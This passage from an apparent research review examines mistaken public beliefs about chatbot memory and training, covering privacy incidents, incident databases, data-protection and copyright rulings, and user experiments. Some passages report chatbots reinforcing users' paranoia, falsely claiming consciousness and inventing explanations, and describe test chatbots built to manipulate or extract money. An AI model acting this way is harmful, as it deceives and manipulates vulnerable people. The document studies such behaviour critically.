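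To test the idea, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personalities. Each copy's paranoia increased the other's. No real users took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the test is only weak evidence about what happens to people. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis or mania in British clinics, though they acknowledge that it's hard to infer a cause from such cases. People who aren't ill can also find a chatbot's claims about itself convincing.

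The chatbot's new style comes from the context window or product memory, not from a change in the weights. When two people find that "their" chatbots use the same phrases, a simpler explanation is that they are using the same model and have written similar things to it, but they may take the match as a sign that the awakening has spread.

Chatbots can also give false explanations that involve other users. In *Texas Woman Uses ChatGPT. Then She Hears Background Noise* (Bjella, 2026), a woman says she heard noise while using ChatGPT, which told her it came from "other people" in the next room who couldn't hear her. This explanation was false because a language model isn't in a room. The noise may still have been real, and a recording would be better evidence of its source than anything ChatGPT wrote.

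A support worker who reads "I have woken the AI" in a report may close it because the claim is false. But the full conversation might show that the chatbot had claimed to be conscious and agreed with a frightened person for days. The company would need to fix that behaviour whatever the person believed, and the person might need help from family or a doctor. Dohnány and colleagues warn that safety tests often use short, simulated conversations, which can miss behaviour that develops over a long one. A report that includes only the last few messages can miss it too.

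### What the incident databases record

The AI Incident Database groups news reports into numbered incidents. Its entry for March 2023 has fields for the date, the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. It lists "Large language models" among the systems and "Large language model developers" among the developers, although the fault was in the software around the model. An automatic classifier filed the incident under "obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information". This category describes the harm well enough, but a caching fault, a stolen password and a memorised phone number could all fit it.

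The AI Incident Database handles Whiteside's case more carefully. Its entry was once titled "ChatGPT Account Compromise Leads to Unintended Data Exposure". The title *Alleged ChatGPT Account Compromise Reportedly Led to Unintended Data Exposure* allows for some doubt, but it still gives OpenAI's explanation, which Whiteside doubted.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports. Its record of the same case is titled *ChatGPT Data Leak Exposes User Conversations and Credentials* (2024), even though the summary repeats OpenAI's explanation that accounts were compromised. The record has fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the severity and the system's task, but none for how the information got out.

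The monitor also adds a machine-written comment to each news article, and these comments disagree about the cause:

- The comment on an article in The Hans India blames compromised passwords, "not a direct malfunction" of the AI system.
- The comment on an article in Mint mentions the compromised account, then concludes that strangers' chats on the screen indicate a system failure or misuse.
- The comment on an article in Merca2.0 links the leaks to prompts that repeat a word, a method researchers had used a few months earlier to extract memorised training data.

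Someone counting incidents by cause could put this one in any of three groups. Counting articles would be even less reliable, because dozens of outlets covered one man's account. On February 2, three days after OpenAI gave its explanation, News18 still described ChatGPT as leaking conversations to random people.

The entry for shared links has a similar problem. AI Incident Database's *Users of ChatGPT* lists an incident in which search engines and archives picked up more than 100,000 conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Grok and other chatbots. It describes the conversations as marked "discoverable", which was the wording of ChatGPT's checkbox. The other products may not have had such a checkbox.

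Companies have better evidence, but their feedback tools can miss some of it. Clicking thumbs-down sends the company the conversation, but not the title of a stranger's chat in the user's sidebar or a chat that appears in Google's results. Meta's employees had a group where they could describe anything odd, and one of them learned about the notification permission from a colleague there.

### A minimum record

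A question is worth including on an incident report form if two possible causes would produce different answers to it. The form has enough questions when every pair of causes would produce different answers to at least one question. The cases above suggest seven causes to tell apart when private information turns up where it shouldn't.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
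| Somebody else is using the account | Unfamiliar logins; whole conversations the user didn't write | The user changes the password; the company ends the other sessions |
| A fault mixes up accounts | No unfamiliar logins; other users report the same thing within hours | The company |
| Product memory | The detail is in a saved memory or an old chat, perhaps from someone who shares the account | The user deletes the source |
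| A public link | The page opens without a login | The user disables the link; the company and search engines remove the page |
| A device permission | The detail matches something on the user's own phone or computer | The user withdraws the permission; the company reconsiders the default |
| Memorised text | The same model produces the same detail in another account with memory off, and the text was public before training | The developer |
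| Invented text | The detail changes when the user asks again, and matches no real record | The developer |

Six pieces of information separate most of these:

- **Model and version.** Investigators need these to repeat the test for memorised text. The report should also name the app or website, because a fault may affect only one of them.
- **Time, with the time zone.** OpenAI could match reports from March 2023 to a change it had made at 1 a.m. Pacific time. "Earlier this week" would have been much less useful.
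- **Memory setting.** Without it, a detail from an old chat can look like something the model has learned. The user should also copy any relevant saved memory.
- **Account access.** This covers recent logins, anyone who shares the account, connected apps and device permissions. Whiteside's case turned on the logins, and the Signal case on a permission.
- **Sharing status.** The user should list any links they have made and, because of the flaw that OpenAI fixed in October 2026, any shared chats they have recently opened.
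- **Full transcript.** It shows whether Tay was repeating the previous message, or how a chatbot came to claim that it was conscious. A screenshot of the whole window should go with it, since a stranger's words in the sidebar suggest different causes from the same words in a reply.

The record would also help with complaints about quality, since a company could see which version and settings had produced a bad answer.

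Users can't supply all of this. In January 2024 they couldn't see their own logins, and the Muse user couldn't search other people's accounts for his unexplained balances. The company has to supply the rest, and an outside investigator may need to check it if the company has an interest in the result.

A full transcript can also expose private information. The link Whiteside sent to Ars Technica revealed more passwords than his screenshots did. The full transcript should therefore go privately to the company, and a public database should get a copy without names, passwords and other personal details.

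The form should also have separate boxes for what the user saw and what they think caused it. Whiteside could then have written "conversations I didn't write" in the first and "ChatGPT is leaking" in the second. When OpenAI found the logins from Sri Lanka, an editor would have had to correct only the second box.

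## Laws, rulings and institutional policies

Any law or workplace policy about what people may type into a chatbot, or what a company must delete, depends on some idea of where the information goes, and sometimes that idea is a folk theory. A wrong guess in a rule is harder to correct than one on an incident form, and it affects everyone the rule covers. Judges and regulators who have studied the technology also disagree with each other about what a trained model contains, so a member of the public who disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily confused.

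### What journals tell their authors

Lin examined the AI policies of the publisher SAGE, the American Psychological Association (APA) and the Association for Psychological Science (APS) as they stood on April 1, 2026. Lin agrees with their emphasis on disclosing AI use, checking citations and keeping manuscripts confidential, but finds folk theories in the policies' stated reasons.

The APA warns that "the organization which runs the generative AI will likely have access to" whatever someone enters. Lin objects that this warning conflates the model with the company's logs and treats all products alike. If a psychologist runs an open model on their own computer, for instance, no outside organisation receives the text. Lin would have the policy address where the data are stored (weights, context window, logs or other databases), who can access each location, and what rules govern keeping the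 data and training on them.

This is a little unfair to the APA. Its warning is correct for a reviewer about to paste a confidential manuscript into a personal ChatGPT account, and the word "likely" leaves room for exceptions. But the warning doesn't help reviewers work out which tools would be safe. They might avoid a harmless offline program, or turn off training and assume the company won't store the manuscript either.

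Lin finds similar problems in other sentences.

| Policy wording | What it merges, according to Lin | What Lin would ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE and APS: a model may reproduce substantial text from other sources | Memorised passages and everything else a model writes | Is the text nearly word for word, or does it borrow ideas or structure that need a citation anyway? |
| SAGE and APS: some models have training data only up to a certain date, so their knowledge is incomplete | The weights and a product that may also search the web | Does this system look up current sources, and how did anyone verify the main claims? |
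| APS: models can write things that are "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" | The way a model is trained and what the whole system can do | Which prompt, settings and tools produced the text, and how did anyone check it? |
| SAGE and APS: models can't replicate human creative and critical thinking | Skill at a task and having a human-like mind | Which task, and how reliably does this system do it? |

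Better-worded policies might not change much. Lin cites an analysis in which roughly 70% of journals had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. Authors still rarely disclosed their use of AI, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without one.

Courts have also written loosely worded rules. After citations made up by an AI came to light in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, some judges required lawyers to disclose "AI use" in general. Under such a rule, a lawyer might have to report using a chatbot to fix commas, although the real danger is unchecked citations. Lin prefers the approach of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which distinguishes between a model as first trained, an adapted model, and a finished product.

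### Whether a model contains personal data

The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data. Whether those rights extend to a model depends on whether its weights contain personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, concludes that the weights don't.

The paper's main argument starts from how a model handles text. Software splits the text into short pieces called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training makes "ller" more likely in some contexts to follow "Mü" than "he", which would complete the German word *Mühe* (effort). The Hamburg Commissioner regards this likelihood as a fact about language, not about Mia Müller. A vehicle identification number is different because it identifies one car and so, indirectly,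 its owner. The paper also rejects a comparison with encryption, because the right key restores an encrypted file but no key can turn a model back into its training data.

The Hamburg Commissioner accepts that people have made some models reproduce training data, but doubts that this settles whether the models contain personal data. Under EU case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extracting memorised text takes expertise, and checking that the model hasn't invented it requires the training data. In one study, the queries cost only $200, but that excludes the researchers' time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

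If the paper is right, someone who gets false information about themselves from a company's chatbot can ask the company to correct or erase the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but can't demand a change to the model. A company may also use a model that another firm trained unlawfully, because the firm that trained it is responsible for the violation.

The argument about tokens is weak by itself. The letter "M" in a printed book reveals nothing about Mia Müller either, but the book can still contain her address. The argument about effort is stronger but doesn't cover every case. A chatbot without web search can give a famous politician's date of birth, and asking for it takes no special expertise.

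Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report. But Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the Hamburg finding controversial. *Do LLMs store personal data?*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticised the question itself.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, took a different position at the request of the Irish regulator. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights in mathematical form. Information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, which undercuts the argument about tokens. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

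- that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data
- that someone could get such data by asking it questions, even by accident

Regulators have to judge each model separately, using evidence from the company. Some models fail because of what they were built to do, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

Both documents use the legal test of what someone could reasonably do to identify a person. Much of the dispute is therefore about how easily personal data can be extracted from models, which researchers can measure. A model trained on carefully filtered text might pass the test even if one trained on raw web pages failed. Under the EDPB's approach, someone who believes "my data is in the model" could be right, at least about facts that appear on many websites, but probably not about a remark typed once into a chat.

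The EDPB's opinion leaves a lot undecided. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in it, and predicts that national regulators will reach different conclusions. Germany's federal data protection regulator, the BfDI, then held its own *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

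### Song lyrics and stock photographs

Copyright law raises the same question, and in November 2025 courts in Munich and London seemed to give opposite answers.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court ruled that the lyrics were reproduced both inside the model and when the chatbot delivered them to a user. German law lets companies copy works to prepare data for analysis, but the court held that this exception doesn't cover the training itself. The law firm CMS explains that the judges thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in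 Germany.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court accepted that training data is hard to remove from a model, but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests filters, licences or retraining. By the court's reasoning, though, a filter would stop the chatbot from outputting the disputed lyrics but leave them in its weights.

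In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin).

The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to, and both courts could be right about what was in the model they considered. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty never argued that the model stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" under British law because creating the weights would have infringed copyright, and that Stability AI had imported it into the UK. The London court therefore didn't have to settle a dispute over memorised photographs, while the Munich court was considering a chatbot that could produce the lyrics. A language model may well memorise a hit song more thoroughly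 than an image generator memorises one stock photo among millions.

Lawyers also disagree about the Munich ruling. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court mistook training for copying and stretched the meaning of "reproduction". TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* calls parts of the reasoning helpful and others unconvincing.

More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find that American copyright law and earlier cases offer little help in deciding whether a model's weights can be a copy. They expect courts to rule that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

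Under that test, a model trained on both a famous song and an obscure one could contain a copy of only the famous one. If a company added a filter that made a work harder to extract, the model might no longer count as containing a copy, even though nobody had changed its weights. Lemley and Cooper themselves consider the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy.

None of the European disputes is over:

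- **Getty v Stability AI.** On December 16, 2025, Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point on which she thought reasonable lawyers might differ. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.
- **GEMA v OpenAI.** OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026.
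- **GEMA v Suno.** On July 31, 2026, the same Munich court ruled largely against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the case involved six songs, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages, but the ruling isn't final.
- **Like Company v Google.** This is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court. A Hungarian publisher claims that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in Gemini's answers. An advocate general has advised the court, which is free to disagree, and it has yet to rule.

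*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) separates training from retrieval (fetching articles to answer a question), two processes that users often confuse. Szpunar concludes that training involves making copies, though he describes some of his views on training as provisional. He advises the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Retrieval, however, could infringe the publisher's rights in some circumstances. A reader who recognises their own article in a chatbot's answer may assume that the model learned it, when the product may have fetched it from the web moments earlier.

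### How far a deletion request goes

In May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs kept as evidence. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep the ones it had already saved.

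The table compares this order with the right to erasure and the training opt-out.

| Where the data sits | Right to erasure under the GDPR | Training opt-out | Order to preserve OpenAI's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Covers what the user typed and what the chatbot answered | No effect | No effect |
| Product memory | Covers stored notes about the user | No effect | Aimed at logs, not at what the chatbot recalls |
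| Chat logs | Covers them, with exceptions such as legal claims | No effect, so the company still stores chats | OpenAI had to keep logs even after the user deleted the chat |
| Copies for training | Covers them while they can still identify someone | Keeps future chats out | Didn't require OpenAI to train on anything |
| Weights | Not covered, according to Hamburg; depends on the model, according to the EDPB | No effect on models already trained | No effect |

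Someone who deleted a ChatGPT conversation in June 2025 would have seen it disappear from their history as usual, but a court order required OpenAI to keep it. Even a careful reader of OpenAI's privacy policy would have wrongly expected the company to erase it within 30 days. During the few months the order was in effect, people who believed that nothing is ever really deleted were closer to the truth about the logs. But they would have been wrong to think ChatGPT could still use a deleted chat in its answers, since the order only required the logs to be kept as evidence.

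About half the users in the British survey expected a model to eventually lose what it had learned from their deleted chats. The law doesn't clearly give them a right to this. Hamburg holds that the right to erasure doesn't apply to the model, while the EDPB holds that it might. Even so, none of the three big products has a button for unlearning. A company might instead block a person's name in the chatbot's answers, which would look much like erasure to users. Some chatbots have already seemed to lose a fact in this way, when they stopped mentioning it but could still be made to reveal it.

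An opt-out disappoints people for a different reason. A user may opt out because they don't want anyone at the company to read their messages. The setting doesn't prevent this, though it removes one reason staff might read them.

### Whether mistaken beliefs change the rules

People's beliefs have a small formal role in European law. A company that wants to train a model on personal data without consent can claim a "legitimate interest", which a regulator weighs against the rights of the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) counts people's reasonable expectations as part of that balance. To judge those expectations, a regulator may look at what the company told people, the privacy settings it offered, and whether people know that their data is online.

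If most people came to assume that chatbots train on everything, that belief could work against them, because a company could argue that its training surprised nobody. People who assume that a chatbot forgets every conversation would have a stronger case that the training surprised them. But expectations are only one factor, and a regulator can ask whether they are reasonable as well as common.

It also seems plausible that mistaken beliefs affect which laws people support, though there is little direct evidence so far. For example, someone who thinks that deleting a chat also removes it from the model has little reason to ask for a law on unlearning. The surveys described earlier measured beliefs, worries and precautions, but none showed that correcting a belief changes which rules people want. Malki and colleagues suspect that people misread the word "training", which might explain why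 so few worried about it, but not which laws they would support. People who understand chatbots better may also differ in education, age or trust in companies, so a correlation between knowledge and support for a law wouldn't show that one caused the other.

The evidence on complaints to regulators is no better. Ruschemeier's *Generative AI and Data Protection* describes American lawsuits against Google and OpenAI over possible privacy violations, but a lawsuit doesn't show how many people complained because they misunderstood the technology. The misfiled incidents in public databases show that a wrong explanation can get into an official record, but not how often regulators receive such explanations or act on them. To find out, a regulator would have to record what each person thought had happened and then establish the real cause.

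Lin argues that folk theories distort policy, and the publishers' wording fits that argument, but the policy writers may have understood the technology and kept the wording simple for busy authors.

There is also a good case that people can make sound demands without understanding how chatbots learn or remember. They can ask for a result, such as "don't show my messages to strangers" or "stop telling people I committed a crime", and leave the method to engineers. Most people want safe medicines without knowing any pharmacology. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the customer didn't have to explain what was in the model's weights. European data protection law is often similar, since a company that claims its model is anonymous has to give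 the regulator evidence.

Even Hamburg and the EDPB disagree on whether a model contains personal data, so it would be unreasonable to make people settle the question before they complain. A demand can also be sensible when the theory behind it is wrong. For example, someone may want a chatbot company to keep less of what they type because they think the chatbot "learns everything". Keeping less would also limit what a thief, a court or a curious employee could find in the logs.

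A person who asks a company to "delete what you know about me" may not get that result. The company could erase the chat logs, clear product memory, filter the chatbot's answers or retrain the model. Someone has to know the difference to check whether the company has done enough. That could be a regulator or a consumer group acting for everyone else, so most people don't need this technical knowledge.

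People have a harder time demanding rules about practices they don't know exist. For example, a thumbs-down can send a whole conversation into training even if the user has opted out. Users who don't know this are unlikely to ask for the opt-out to cover feedback.

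## Experiments on explanations, notices and trust

A user who doesn't know that a thumbs-down can send a chat into training could simply be told. Researchers have tested explanations and notices for years, but saying that one "worked" can mean three different things. Take someone who wants to delete a ChatGPT conversation.

- **Understanding:** they can predict what the system will do. They know that a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from.
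- **Calibrated trust:** they rely on the system about as much as it deserves. They trust the delete button to clear the chat from their history, but not to clear the memory.
- **Behaviour:** they act on what they know. They open the settings and delete the memory too.

A notice can achieve one of these without the others. It can also raise trust in a product people should trust less, so a rise in trust isn't a success in itself.

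*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between explanations that people find understandable, explanations that help them do something, and explanations that match what the model computed. A readable, persuasive explanation can still be wrong about the model. Similarly, a privacy notice could reassure users that their data was deleted while the company keeps a copy in its logs.

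Few experiments measure all three outcomes, but *Neural Transparency* (2025) comes close. Each participant designed a chatbot, and a random half of them saw a forecast of its personality before talking to it. The researchers set out to measure how well people predicted the chatbot's behaviour, whether they changed their design, and how much they trusted the system.

### An emotion meter that showed its working

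In 2018, Springer and Whittaker tested a web page called the E-meter, which rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. The software gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and updated the rating as the user typed. One version showed only a dial, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating, which revealed nearly everything the software did.

The researchers recruited 41 people online, assigned them at random to one version, and asked them to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience. Afterwards, participants rated their own writing, reported the E-meter's rating and judged its accuracy. Let *v* be the gap between the two ratings. The researchers' regression then predicts these accuracy scores:

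dial only: 6.99 − 1.74*v*

dial and coloured words: 5.59 − 0.68*v*

When the E-meter's rating matched the writer's own (*v* = 0), the dial alone scored 7.0 and the coloured version 5.6. When the ratings differed by three points, the dial alone scored 1.8 and the coloured version 3.6. The two versions scored the same at a gap of about 1.3 points. The coloured explanation therefore reassured people who thought the E-meter had misread them, but unsettled people who had been content with it. One participant noticed that the E-meter had counted "thrilled" as positive in the sentence "I was not thrilled".

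Springer and Whittaker treat people's loss of confidence as a problem for designers. But the E-meter couldn't handle the word "not", and its model explained only about a quarter of the variation in people's moods, so those who lost confidence may have ended up with a more accurate view of the system. The study measured how accurate people thought the system was, which doesn't show whether they trusted it to the right degree.

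In a companion paper, *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 74 people use both versions. Before trying them, participants expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate (4.57 against 4.24). Afterwards, 37 preferred each version. About a quarter of those who chose the dial said that it took the whole context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same word list. Because the dial hid how the software worked, users could believe it was more sophisticated than it was.

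The paper also reports interviews with 12 students, apparently the same 12 as in the other paper, so the two sets of interviews shouldn't count as separate evidence. Some students wanted to see only the most emotional words. Several were puzzled that the E-meter treated "I" as slightly negative, although other research has linked frequent use of "I" to low mood.

Springer and Whittaker therefore proposed progressive disclosure: starting with a simple explanation and letting people ask for more. Six of the students used a similar design, with a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" that they could press after writing. Six people are too few to show that this works better than giving everyone the details at once.

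In a chatbot, the first layer might be the line "Saved to memory", with a link to the rules on storage. This short notice has to be true by itself, since many people won't open the link. OpenAI's checkbox for making shared chats "discoverable" did not meet this requirement.

Both 2018 papers also cite the experiment in which placebo controls raised satisfaction with a news feed. Other studies they cite found that people rated random output as moderately accurate, and that animations that only simulated transparency could make people overconfident. A chatbot user's report that a memory panel makes them feel in control is therefore weak evidence that the panel works. Testing the panel requires deleting a memory and checking whether it comes back, as researchers have done with test accounts.

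### When people can predict an algorithm

People might not need to know how a system works inside if they can predict what it will do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that people can do this, even for a very complex algorithm, when it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind the algorithm comes easily to mind. Likes are available because every post displays them. The share of punctuation marks that are commas is not.
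- **Compact:** the algorithm's behaviour fits a single idea. Likes, replies and reposts can all count as "engagement". A feed that ranks some posts by good writing and others by bad writing has no such unifying idea.
- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the idea as the person would. A feed that ranks posts by how caring they are isn't aligned if its software often misjudges what is caring.

The researchers tested this with 1,250 Americans and 25 algorithms for ranking political Twitter posts, assigning about 50 people to each. Participants saw a feed with their assigned algorithm's highest-ranked posts at the top and some of its lowest-ranked at the bottom. They practised on pairs of posts, with feedback, and then predicted which post in each new pair the algorithm would rank higher.

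When the algorithm met all three conditions, people were right 85% of the time, compared with 54% otherwise and 50% for guessing. Applying the correction for guessing used for survey questions gives 70% and 8%. People were right 79.6% of the time about the least predictable of the five algorithms that met every condition, and 61.6% of the time about the most predictable of the other 20. Meeting only one or two conditions brought no significant benefit.

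The complexity of a feed's algorithm had little effect on whether people could predict it. People could predict a feed that used a deep learning model to find toxic posts, but not one that counted words such as "I" and "me". Most of those who failed never came up with the right explanation. Among people whose feed did not depend on engagement, 44% thought it did.

Some people predicted well with the wrong theory. Many participants whose feed was ranked by likes thought that replies or reposts mattered, but they still did well because sorting those posts by replies or reposts gave the same order. Two people whose feed ranked posts by first-person pronouns got nearly every answer right by placing posts 15 to 17 days old lower.

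The experiment took about 20 minutes, and the feeds did not change or adapt to the user. Some of the algorithms were deliberately strange, such as one that ranked posts by odd digits in their like and view counts. The gap between 85% and 54% might be smaller for algorithms that companies would use.

### What this implies for explaining memory

Product memory differs from user to user and keeps changing, so applying the three conditions to it is partly guesswork. They still suggest where an explanation is likely to fail.

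A line beside each reply that used a memory would bring the memory feature to mind when it matters, which a settings page that people never open can't do. Explaining compactly what happens to what people type is harder, because the context window, product memory and chat logs follow different rules. A product could still give each one a name and a short rule, such as "Notes: used in later chats until you delete them". People would probably find three short rules easier to use than a long privacy policy.

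Whether users' expectations match what a chatbot does depends on the product as well as on the wording of its explanations. Someone who thinks ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button makes it forget will mispredict what it does. Deleting a conversation with Claude did roughly what most people would expect under the older version of memory, but not under the newer one. Anthropic could explain this better, but making deletion work the way people expect might help more.

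The feed ranked by likes also shows why tests of such explanations need care. If a user complains about long answers, someone who believes in live learning and someone who knows about the context window will both predict a shorter reply. A researcher who asked only about the next reply would mark both as correct. It would be better to ask about a new chat with memory turned off, where only the person who believes in live learning would predict short answers.

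### Machines, tools or companions

Many folk theories begin by comparing a chatbot to something else, such as a tutor who remembers last week's lesson. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different comparison would change what people believe. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 Americans without a computing background to watch either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far these models had each of 40 mental capacities, including remembering things.

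The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect. If this holds more widely, calling a chatbot a companion can strengthen beliefs about its mind, but calling it a machine may do little to weaken them. People who watched any video were also more confident in their ratings than those who watched none (4.95 against 4.47), although the two groups' average ratings were about the same.

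"Remembering things" is also too vague to reveal what people think about memory. A person could agree because ChatGPT keeps notes about them, or because they think it retrains itself every night.

Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and found the same effect, so the result wasn't a fluke of the first sample. Nobody from the first study was tested again, so the repeat doesn't show that the effect lasted. The new participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of prepared answers attributed to an invented chatbot, Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen.

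When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video agreed with the inconsistent answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall. The video therefore changed how often people followed Theta, at least when something was visibly wrong, without changing what they believed about the models. The companion video changed those beliefs but not how often people followed Theta, so a change in belief didn't automatically change behaviour.

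Explanations and sources shown beside an answer may matter more than a general lesson. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. If this carries over to memory, a fluent paragraph about what a chatbot remembers could lead people to trust it too much, and a link to the stored note would be safer. The CNTI interviewees rarely opened links, though, so people may check sources more carefully in an experiment than at home.

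### Short lessons about training

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a more active lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. In their game, LLMimic, people play the part of a language model in training. They first choose the next word in a sentence, then imitate sample answers, and then pick the better of two acceptable replies. A score gets worse when they choose badly. The game also covers how a model can produce manipulative or biased text.

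In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or recommended hotels.

| Outcome | LLMimic (141 people) | History video (133 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated AI literacy, out of 70 | 55.2 | 51.4 |
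| Trust in AI, before and after, out of 7 | 5.13 to 4.70 | 4.91 to 4.54 |
| Odds of being persuaded | 42% lower | Baseline |

The difference in literacy is about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But people rated their own knowledge, and in the Rutgers survey such self-ratings were a poor guide to what daily AI users knew. LLMimic may have taught people how training works, made them feel better informed, or both.

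Trust fell by similar amounts in the two groups, perhaps because both lessons covered AI's limits. The study had no group that went without a lesson, so it's hard to say how much of the fall either lesson caused.

The most interesting result is the drop in persuasion, though the 42% refers to the odds of being persuaded, not the number of people persuaded. If half the control group had been persuaded, 42% lower odds would mean about 37% in the LLMimic group. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1% to 66% lower odds. Since the game included examples of persuasion, people may have resisted because they recognised the tactics, without understanding much about training.

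Nobody asked whether LLMimic corrected the belief that a chatbot learns while people talk to it, and the game could encourage that belief. One participant said the game had helped them understand their part in "helping train these AI agents". That is partly right, since companies train on users' chats and ratings, but a player could easily conclude that each reply they rate changes the model at once. A final round in which the weights freeze and a user starts chatting would make the difference between training and chatting clear.

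*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a school workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. The researchers tested the students two days later but didn't measure how long the benefit lasted. They also assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Longer follow-ups are possible. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an experiment on misconceptions about subjects other than chatbots, contacted people again after ten days and two months. At two months, 326 people responded, and dropout by then ranged from 8% to 20% across the groups. Follow-ups matter even more for lessons about chatbots than for most other lessons, because a correct answer about memory can become wrong when the company changes the product.

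### Showing people what their memories give away

*Ghost of the past* provides the most direct test of a memory interface. The study began with the interviews mentioned earlier, with 40 students and others recruited through a Chinese university campus. Only five understood how memory could carry over between chats. Thirty hadn't noticed any notification when a product added something to memory, and 35 had never opened the memory panel. Of the five who had opened it, three deleted everything and two kept everything.

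The researchers then built MemoAnalyzer, a browser plug-in that lists the private facts a language model could infer from someone's messages and saved memories. It shows sensitive facts in red and less sensitive ones in blue, with a more solid color when the model is more confident in its guess. Users can click on a guess to see the messages behind it, with the revealing words highlighted, and edit or delete them. This addresses the belief that leaving out a name is enough to protect privacy.

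Thirty-six people used each of three systems for five days: an imitation of ChatGPT's memory panel, a version with no memory, in which they copied old text by hand, and MemoAnalyzer. The researchers had language models search 25 participants' messages and memories for private facts. GPT-4o could infer 22.3% fewer facts with MemoAnalyzer than with the ChatGPT-style panel, and 4.6% fewer than with manual copying. People spent about 30 seconds per task managing their privacy with MemoAnalyzer, compared with 24 with the panel.

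That is encouraging, but there are reasons for caution:

- MemoAnalyzer used GPT-4o to decide what to flag, so a test that also uses GPT-4o favours it. A large model from another company gave a similar result.
- The statistics are weaker than the paper reports. Its test values for the two large models correspond to *p*-values of about 0.02, where it reports less than 0.01. For a third, smaller model the value is about 0.08, which wouldn't usually count as significant.
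- Participants worked on set tasks and disguised their personal details. They might behave differently with their own medical questions.
- In the experiment, an edit replaced the old text. In a real product, the company has already received the original and may keep it in its chat logs.

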